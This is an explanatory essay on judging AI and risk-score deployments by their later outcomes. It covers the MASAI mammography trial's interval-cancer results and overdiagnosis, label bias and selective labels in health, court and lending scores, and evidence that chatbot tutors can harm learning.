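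A narrow margin of error can make a forecast look more reliable than it is. The experts at the workshop noted that an index often gives a much narrower margin than the late outcome itself would. The margin covers chance variation in the predictions, but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. The head teacher's forecast of +5 from homework marks would also have had a narrow margin, and including more pupils would have narrowed it further.

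Validating an early measure of wellbeing requires long experiments that record wellbeing at the end, followed by a check of which early signs predicted the effects. Sigerson and colleagues think even a few long experiments can show whether a given index works, although learning a new index from experiments alone takes many more. Some platforms already keep comparison groups that go without a feature for a long time, and these groups could be used for validation if the companies measured more than activity.

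In the meantime, Fleming and DeMets recommend a more limited use of early measures, in small, early drug trials, to decide whether a treatment is promising enough to justify a large trial that counts deaths or symptoms. Someone evaluating AI tutors could similarly use a quiz after four weeks to drop the tutors that already do badly and choose which of the others to follow until the exam.

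## What did the largest trial of AI in breast screening count as success?

Researchers can tell within weeks whether AI helps radiologists, the doctors who read scans, find more cancers. But screening is meant to prevent deaths, which take many years to count. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, the largest completed trial of AI in cancer screening, used an outcome that takes longer to measure than detection but less time than deaths. Its researchers counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years or so after a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) had seemed clear.

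### One reader or two

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. Many countries are short of radiologists, so the MASAI team tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

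A commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious spots. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 39% of these women, so they were not just following the software. The trial therefore tested radiologists and AI working together under one set of rules, which another hospital might not follow.

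### Three analyses and three standards

The team planned several analyses in advance and published them in three stages. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety check made after about 80,000 women had taken part. The team worried that a single reader would miss cancers, so they set a minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to that minimum.

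*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number, type and stage of the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the primary outcome, which is the main measure researchers choose in advance to judge a trial. This was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

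| Published | Women analysed | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and about 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. A hospital manager who cared only about workload could have called the trial a success in 2023.

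### Why count cancers between screenings?

Interval cancers usually have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening, and each one is a case in which screening did not help the woman. Their number is also a less misleading measure of progress than the number of cancers found at screening. A more sensitive test can find more cancers at screening by picking up harmless ones, but that alone won't lower the number that appear later.

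Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers than ordinary mammography. Nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers, so the extra cancers may matter less than they seem to. Older software for marking suspicious spots also had disappointing results. In one study it raised detection of in situ cancers (abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue) by 34%, without a matching rise in detection of invasive cancers.

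An interval cancer is a bad event in itself, but the trial also uses the interval cancer rate as an early, imperfect measure of advanced disease and death. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed and another 22% had shown small but significant signs, while 41% were not visible even in hindsight. The rate also leaves out advanced cancers found at the next screening, which may be just as dangerous.

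### A margin of 20%

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Researchers use this design when a new method has an advantage, such as saving work, and they want to show that it is not much worse than the old one. They must decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. Lång and colleagues set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the saving in radiologists' work. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with double reading, so the limit was 1.76 × 1.20 = 2.11 per 1,000. That allows about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. A manager with too few radiologists might be more willing to accept this than a woman going for screening.

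The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. AI-supported reading would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial passed narrowly, because the comparison depends on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. The usual formula for the confidence interval reproduces the published upper limit of 1.18. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the formula gives 1.21, and the trial would have missed its margin. If both groups had had 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33. AI-supported reading therefore had to do better than double reading in this sample to show that it was not much worse. A miss would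 have shown only that 106,000 women were too few to rule out harm, not that AI was harmful.

### The 12% in the headlines

A ratio of 0.88 is a fall of 12%, which many news reports presented as a finding, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* describes the result more accurately. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The true effect may well be a reduction, but the trial did not establish one.

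ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the press text from the Lancet, also stresses that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description. The same formula gives a range from about 51% fewer to 8% more, so this difference could also be chance. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further and told readers that AI had for the first time been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. That would require the fall in interval cancers to be real, and most patients would probably also want to know whether they would live longer.

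### 76 more cancers found, 11 fewer later

Doctors diagnosed more breast cancers in the AI group over the whole period, from the screening to the end of follow-up. The 12% reduction in "breast cancer diagnosis" that the press text attributes to AI covers only the years after screening.

| | With AI | Double reading | Difference | Difference per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 | +1.41 |
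| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 | −0.21 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 | +1.20 |

For every interval cancer that AI may have prevented, the radiologists found about seven extra cancers at screening. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours at the start. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65 between them, since a rough 95% interval for it runs from 10 to 120. The rest must be cancers that AI helped to find and that would otherwise have been detected only after the follow-up ended, or never.

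Finding a cancer of the second kind is overdiagnosis. The woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry because of a tumour that would never have troubled her, such as one so slow that she dies of something else first. No one can identify an overdiagnosed woman, because doctors treat her and the treatment seems to have worked. To detect overdiagnosis, researchers have to compare the total cancers diagnosed in different groups over many years.

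Suppose doctors would diagnose another 1,000 cancers (an invented figure) in each group over the next ten years if AI had found none early.

| Cancers diagnosed | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| So far | 420 | 355 |
| Next ten years, if all 65 extra cancers were found early | 935 | 1,000 |
| Total in that case | 1,355 | 1,355 |
| Next ten years, if all 65 were harmless | 1,000 | 1,000 |
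| Total in that case | 1,420 | 1,355 |

The first row is the same in both cases, so two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish finding dangerous cancers early from overdiagnosis. Both are probably happening. Longer follow-up helps, but it can mislead if the clinics start using AI for everyone. The AI will then find harmless tumours in the double-reading group too, and the gap between the two groups' totals will close even though some women in both had treatment they didn't need.

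Gommers and colleagues also report a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening (262 of 355 without AI, 338 of 420 with it). Overdiagnosis also raises this figure. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been harmless and the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%, without helping anyone.

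The types of cancer found are better evidence of whether the extra detections mattered. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues point out that low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and that about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 under double reading. This is good reason to think that many of the extra cancers mattered. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly.

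Recent research on ordinary mammography is reassuring too. Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues compared all eight randomised trials of mammography with records from Denmark, where some regions began screening 17 years before others. They concluded that overdiagnosis accounts for less than 5% of the cancers found, according to HealthDay's *Less Overdiagnosis In Breast Cancer Screening Than Thought, Study Finds* (2026). Some earlier estimates were 30% to 50%. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Reassess a Major Risk of Breast Cancer Screening* explains that diagnoses rise when screening starts and should fall later, so researchers can mistake the rise for overdiagnosis if a study stops too soon.

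This is a reason not to treat the 65 extra cancers as overdiagnosis, but it does not show that they were found early. The 5% figure is an average for ordinary screening, and the cancers that radiologists find only with AI may be different. If 5% of the 262 cancers found by double reading were harmless, that would be 13 women. If half of the 76 extra cancers were also harmless, that would add 38 women and raise the overall share with AI to 15%.

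### Is it time to adopt it?

Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using AI-supported screening. An expert panel is more confident in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The panel notes that the 12% fall was not significant but still thinks the trial confirms that AI has a role in screening. It regards the extra cancers detected as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

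The case for adoption does not depend on the 12%. If AI-supported reading is about as safe as double reading and needs 44% fewer readings, radiologists can spend the time on patients who are waiting for a diagnosis. On this view, adoption would fail if interval cancers rose beyond the margin, false alarms increased sharply or the saving in work disappeared, but none of these criteria would reveal overdiagnosis.

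Others want more evidence first. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues, 2025), written before the interval-cancer result, states that there was no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three MASAI analyses and points out that none had deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome, so the effect on both is unknown. Nor did the analyses measure whether radiologists who rely on AI get worse at reading mammograms without it. Someone who puts survival first would have to call the deployment a failure if deaths did not fall, even if every early measure improved.

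That standard is very hard to apply. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites University of Cambridge figures that British screening covers about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, or 0.6 per 1,000 women screened. If AI made screening 10% more effective at preventing deaths, it would prevent about three more among the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, which is far too few to detect.

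Waiting also means evaluating an old version of the product, since MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share hardly changed for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), so the newer version looks better on the early measure but not on the cancers the trial was designed to count. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women.

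Later screening rounds are a more practical test than deaths. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women at the next screening. Lång and colleagues proposed checking this in 2023, and also checking whether the number of in situ cancers falls. In the press text, Lång says there could be a strong case for widespread use if future rounds and cost studies remain favourable. AI would fail by this standard if it kept finding more small cancers in every round while the number of advanced ones stayed the same.

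I think the trial justifies using AI to save radiologists' time, as long as hospitals keep counting interval cancers and tracking the results of later screening rounds. It does not yet justify telling women that AI makes screening more likely to save their lives.

### What other trials count

Most other studies have used outcomes that can be measured sooner. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) judged AI by cancers found and false alarms. The study compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms, so it had no separate group whose later cancers could be counted. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports on two British studies, one of which found that AI could increase detection by 10.4%.

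*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised or paired trials and found a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. Another programme therefore cannot safely expect to match MASAI's 29% increase, and the paper recommends local testing before deployment.

Detection rates can also mislead when the mix of patients changes. Sandler Rahat and colleagues studied a clinic in Israel before and after it began using AI. The clinic's overall detection rate rose from 6.2 per 1,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, but the rate among women aged 50 to 74, the group invited for screening, fell from 3.2 to 1.8. The clinic was also seeing more women for diagnosis than in earlier years. The 2021 rate for women aged 50 to 74 is based on only nine cancers.

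The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published in November 2026, used AI for a different purpose and counted a broader kind of failure. The researchers used AI to identify women at high risk among those whose mammograms seemed clear, then randomly assigned 1,315 of them to have an extra MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the outcome, "early detection failure", as either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months there were 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without the MRI and 4.8 with it.

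This definition includes advanced cancers found at the next screening, which MASAI's primary outcome leaves out. The difference is also much larger, although if the groups were roughly equal in size, it would come from only about 17 women compared with 3. The measure cannot reveal overdiagnosis either, because it does not count a small harmless tumour found by MRI as a failure. The researchers say they need longer follow-up to learn about deaths, according to UA.News' *Sweden*.

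A much larger trial called EDITH began in Britain in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years at 30 sites. The researchers will randomly assign them to standard screening or one of two AI-assisted groups and compare the results, costs and benefits, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*. The Xinhua report says that the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

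If EDITH's three groups were equal in size and had Sweden's rate of interval cancers, each would have about 400 of these cancers. If two groups then had the same number, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 13% fewer to 15% more, which is within a 20% margin. But Britain invites women for screening every three years (LBC, *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*), so a full count of interval cancers could not be ready before about 2032.

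## Whose record decides whether a risk score was right?

When the EDITH researchers count their interval cancers, few people will dispute that those women had cancer. Developers of risk scores often have to rely on a record that is easier to dispute, such as an arrest or a medical bill. A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen to a person. Hospitals use such scores to choose patients for extra care, judges use them when deciding whom to release, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan.

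To build a risk score, a developer fits a formula to past records. The formula uses the facts on file about each person at a given date to predict an outcome label, which records what happened to that person over a set period afterwards. The developer then tests the formula on people left out of the fitting. If the label is a new arrest within three years of leaving prison, a developer working in December 2026 can use only people who left prison by December 2023, and nobody can fully check the new scores until December 2029. Even then, the check will use the same kind of record as the fitting, so if arrests are a poor guide to crime, the score can pass every test and still be wrong about crime.

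### A medical bill in place of an illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use risk scores to fill them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial score. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such scores to about 200 million people a year. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest future need, but the score was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

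The team had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

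The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and discrimination or distrust in the clinic. An accurate forecast of these patients' bills therefore underestimated their needs. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the problem was in the label.

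To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new scores on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. (A score that has to predict illness need not reach the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation sorted patients by their actual illnesses.) The chronic-condition label made the score somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

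Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The developer had some reason to predict total costs, since the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs carefully. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used scores. But these programmes mainly save money by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care, so even a manager who cared only about the budget would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs instead.

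### When has someone reoffended?

Courts and prisons have several records to choose from. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, Durose, Cooper and Snyder (2014) followed a sample representing 404,638 people released from American state prisons and applied six definitions of reoffending.

| What counts as reoffending | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
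| Any new arrest | 43.4% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| An arrest that leads to a court case | 26.3% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| An arrest that leads to a conviction | 23.0% | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| An arrest that leads to a jail or prison sentence | 17.5% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| An arrest that leads to a prison sentence | 10.0% | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| Return to prison, including for breaking release conditions | 30.4% | 49.7% | 55.1% |

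If a score gave these people an average three-year risk of 45%, it would be right for convictions, far too low for arrests and about twice as high as it should be for new prison sentences. The last definition gives a much higher rate than the one above it largely because it includes people who failed a drug test or missed an appointment with a parole officer. The arrest figures cover 30 states, the return-to-prison figures 23 and the others 29, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

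Differences in rearrest rates between groups also depend on the follow-up window. Six months after release, police had rearrested 32.3% of Hispanic, 29.1% of Black and 25.6% of White former prisoners. After five years, the figures were 75.3%, 80.8% and 73.1%. The gap between Hispanic and White people shrank from 6.7 points to 2.2, while the gap between Black and White people grew from 3.5 points to 7.7. An auditor who checks whether a score is equally accurate for each group could reach a different answer with each window.

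Counting only arrests for violent crime changes the comparison again. Durose and colleagues give three-year figures for a smaller set of states, adjusted to match the mix of people released in 1994. The rates for any arrest were 70.7% for Hispanic people, 74.0% for Black people and 68.8% for White people. The rates for violent crime arrests were 18.5%, 25.3% and 19.3%. Hispanic people had a higher rate than White people for any arrest but a slightly lower rate for violent crime. Black people were 8% more likely than White people to be arrested for any crime and 31% more likely to be arrested for a violent one.

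None of these definitions measures crime itself. Arrests depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Convictions remove some of those mistakes, but they take longer and miss guilty people whose cases collapse. Developers of tuberculosis models also have to choose between conflicting definitions of failure, but a laboratory can culture the bacteria, whereas no test can detect an unreported burglary.

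Record-keeping can also change while behaviour stays the same. Adjusted for the mix of prisoners, the share rearrested within three years rose from 66.9% for people released in 1994 to 71.6% for those released in 2005. Over that period, states computerised old paper records and police forces began reporting more minor offences. The share arrested for violent crime, which both sets of records should cover well, barely changed (21.3% and 21.8%). Durose and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two overall rates. A score built on the older records and tested on the newer ones would seem to underestimate risk even if behaviour had not changed.

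### The people whose outcome nobody sees

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a person it detained would have reoffended while free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from heart tracings, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had described a closely related problem in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having a disease, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be badly wrong.

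Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical on paper. A judge who meets them releases 600 and detains 400. Within a year, 120 of the 600 (20%) reoffend. The table gives three possibilities for the other 400.

| If released, how many of the 400 would have reoffended? | Total out of 1,000 | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200, because the judge noticed real signs of danger | 320 | 32% |
| 80, because the judge's impressions were no guide | 200 | 20% |
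| 20, because the judge detained the wrong people | 140 | 14% |

The court's records are identical in all three cases. A score trained on the people released would put the risk at 20%, and a test on other released people would confirm it. If the court then used the score to justify releasing everyone, it would expect 200 people to reoffend, but 320 might.

The safest response is to report a range. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 could have reoffended, so the true risk is between 12% and 52%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for how accurate and fair an algorithm could be when the decision-maker knows things that aren't among the algorithm's inputs. It also gives exact estimates under two further assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to release was unrelated to how they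 would have behaved. The other is that people of every kind had some chance of release.

Lenders have long made similar assumptions when they fill in outcomes for refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes how the developer fits a model to applicants who got loans and uses its predictions as stand-in outcomes for those who did not. In the court example, this method gives 20%, which is correct only in the middle row.

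If decision-makers always refuse a certain kind of person, developers have no similar cases with known outcomes to extrapolate from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections can then fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. They propose treating the experts' consistent judgment as evidence about the missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops the idea for child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a screener decides to look into the call. In simulations with hidden outcomes, combining outcomes with expert judgment predicted best except where the method was expected to fail. However, experts sometimes agree because they share a prejudice, and the developer would then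 be adding that prejudice to the label.

More direct evidence comes from differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges' records show how some people whom stricter judges would have detained behave when released. This evidence doesn't cover people whom every judge would detain. A lender can fill the equivalent gap by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 50 of them and 15 defaulted, it could estimate that about 30% of the whole group would default, with a range of roughly 17% to 43%. A lender can accept the losses in exchange for the information, but a court can hardly run the same experiment with people it believes are dangerous.

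### A loan that changes the next credit score

In both problems, the developer could in principle find a better record of the same event. The problem is harder when the decision changes the event. A patient who gets extra care because of a high score may stay well, which makes the score look like a false alarm. Police who patrol an area more heavily because of past arrests will record more crime there, which makes the forecast look right.

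Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this for lending. A bank receives applications from two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. The model assumes that:

- people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to;
- a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default;
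- the scores of people who are refused do not change on average;
- a loan has to be safer to make money for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score;
- the bank makes as much profit as the rules allow, and there is only one round of lending.

If a group's average score falls, Liu and colleagues call this "active harm". In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

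75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive if p is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money on average only when p is above 80%. Between two-thirds and 80%, loans help borrowers on average but cost the bank money, so a rule that makes the bank lend more can help borrowers. Below two-thirds, both borrowers and the bank lose on average.

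Suppose 100 people apply from a disadvantaged group A and 900 from group B.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Expected score change from a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 720 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 90 | +18.75 |
| 30% | 50 | 90 | −82.5 |

Without any rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 80% of group B and 30% of group A. If a regulator requires equal lending rates, the cheapest way to comply is to lend to 80% of both groups, because group B is so large that turning away its good customers would cost more than the bad loans to group A. An alternative rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The bank then lends to 50 people in group A and cuts its loans to group B from 720 to about 608.

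| Rule | Loans to group A | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 | 3 | +15.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 42 | 8 | +19.5 |
| Equal lending rates | 80 | 51 | 29 | −5.25 |

Equal lending rates look like the fairest result on the day of the decision, but they lower group A's average score, which would have risen with no rule. A bank that uses the new scores will then treat the group as riskier than before. Whether the rule harmed group A again depends on which event is counted, because 51 people in the group received a loan and repaid it under equal lending rates, compared with 27 under no rule.

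Liu and colleagues also ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black and White borrowers as the two groups. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as no rule. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered it. The result depends on both the bank's finances and the fairness rule, and equal opportunity is not always the safer choice. Liu and colleagues prove that, for some score distributions, it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

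In the model, a profit-seeking bank never causes active harm because the bank is assumed to need safer loans than the borrower does. A lender that collects late fees might profit from loans that ruin its customers. The assumption about refused applicants also favors the bank, since someone who cannot get a loan may turn to a worse lender or lose a chance to start a business. Liu and colleagues describe how to add such losses to the model. They also show that if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, fairness rules cause harm in fewer cases, because they partly correct the bank's mistake.

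They suggest aiming at the later outcome directly, by raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the invented case, the bank would lend to the 50 people in group A whom a loan is expected to help and would still lend to 720 in group B. Group A would gain 19.5 points on average, and the bank would lose just over 1% of its profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training method with a similar aim, which looks for the most accurate model that also meets limits on its later effects. The method needs data on how people fared after an earlier model's decisions, so it can't be used until those effects have appeared.

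### Auditing the label

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, whose creators tried the checklist on models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days, includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but a model developer in 2019 could have answered yes in good faith. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a label because it is reliable and well measured. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with fairly ordinary statistics once they had a record of illness to compare with cost. Auditors therefore need access to at least one label that the developer did not use.

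AEquity, an audit method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compares possible labels before a developer chooses one. Its creators applied it to total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in a health-claims dataset. They report that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the biased label and help select a fairer one. If so, a fairly small hospital could run such an audit.

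A better label may still be biased. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it will tend to miss illness in people who rarely see one. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking blood pressure and blood tests, though patients have to visit a clinic for those too. These measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

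The inputs need checking as well as the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score selects, again using the health-cost case. Past visits to specialists, for example, may help predict next year's costs partly because they show who has easy access to specialists. Adding them could make a score better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

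The effect of this work on the scores in use is less clear. *AEquity* used stored, public records, so it shows that a hospital could audit its labels but not that hospitals do. Selective labels remain an active research problem in 2026, and the usual shortcut of testing a score only on people with known outcomes is still risky. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites work from 2023 in which this shortcut substantially distorted estimates of how well a medical model would perform on its intended patients.

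Official criminal justice statistics already offer a simple safeguard by publishing several labels side by side. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' online tool, *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, reports new arrests, new convictions and returns to prison for the same groups of former prisoners. The bureau's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) puts the five-year rate at 71% by arrest and 46% by return to prison. All 34 states could supply arrest data, but only 31 had the necessary court data and 21 the necessary prison data. A developer who wants as many records as possible will therefore tend to choose arrests, the label that depends most on what the police do.

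## When does help from AI become damage to a skill?

We can judge an AI deployment by what people achieve with the AI or by what they can do without it, much as we can measure a person's behaviour by arrests or by convictions. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same deployment, as they did for the AI tutor in the invented school.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling means losing a skill one had, so the natural comparison is with the person's own unaided performance before the AI arrived. A comparison with colleagues who never got the AI is also useful, because changes in workload and equipment can affect performance too. The follow-up has to be long enough for a practised skill to fade. It should also include a test some time after the AI is removed, since a doctor who is rusty for a week has lost much less than one who never recovers.

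A learner may instead fail to acquire the skill at all, which some writers on medical education call "never-skilling". Comparing learners with their earlier selves is then a poor way to measure the harm. Suppose a trainee spots 40% of the tumours on a set of test scans, trains for a year with AI, and then spots 60% without it. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 20 points. But if trainees who learned without AI reached 75%, she is 15 points behind where she could have been. Evaluators have to keep following learners until the stage at which people normally have the skill.

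### Practice marks and exam marks

The best-known trial of AI in school mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared three groups of high school students in Turkey, nearly a thousand in all. One group practised with only a textbook, one with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and one with a version designed to tutor by giving hints rather than answers. All three groups then sat an exam without AI. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* gives the results relative to the textbook group.

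| | Plain chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam, without AI | 17% lower | About the same |

These are relative differences, so if the textbook group had averaged 50 on the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 41.5. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes this gap to students trying to use the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students who had used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

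Practice marks were a bad early measure of learning in this trial. They rose most for the tutoring version, which did not improve exam marks. Whether that version failed depends on why a school would buy it. It did no detectable harm, which may satisfy a school that wants to save teachers' time, but a school that wanted its pupils to learn more mathematics would not have got what it paid for.

A Chinese study that the World Bank cites covers a longer period of about three years, during which AI use among the secondary students it studied rose from almost nothing to about 80%. Straight Arrow reports that their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores in exams without AI fell by 20%. The pattern resembles the Turkish one, but a comparison over time is weaker evidence because it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in those schools.

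### 52 papers out of 1,686

Few studies can show whether these results are typical. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University maintain a collection of research on AI in education. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that only 52 of the collection's 1,686 papers (3%) gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and that only 10 of those 52 involved American schools. The 3% figure makes the field look worse than it is, because the collection includes surveys and reviews that weren't designed to test an effect. But even among the 201 trials and similar studies in the latest batch, only 32 met the team's standard.

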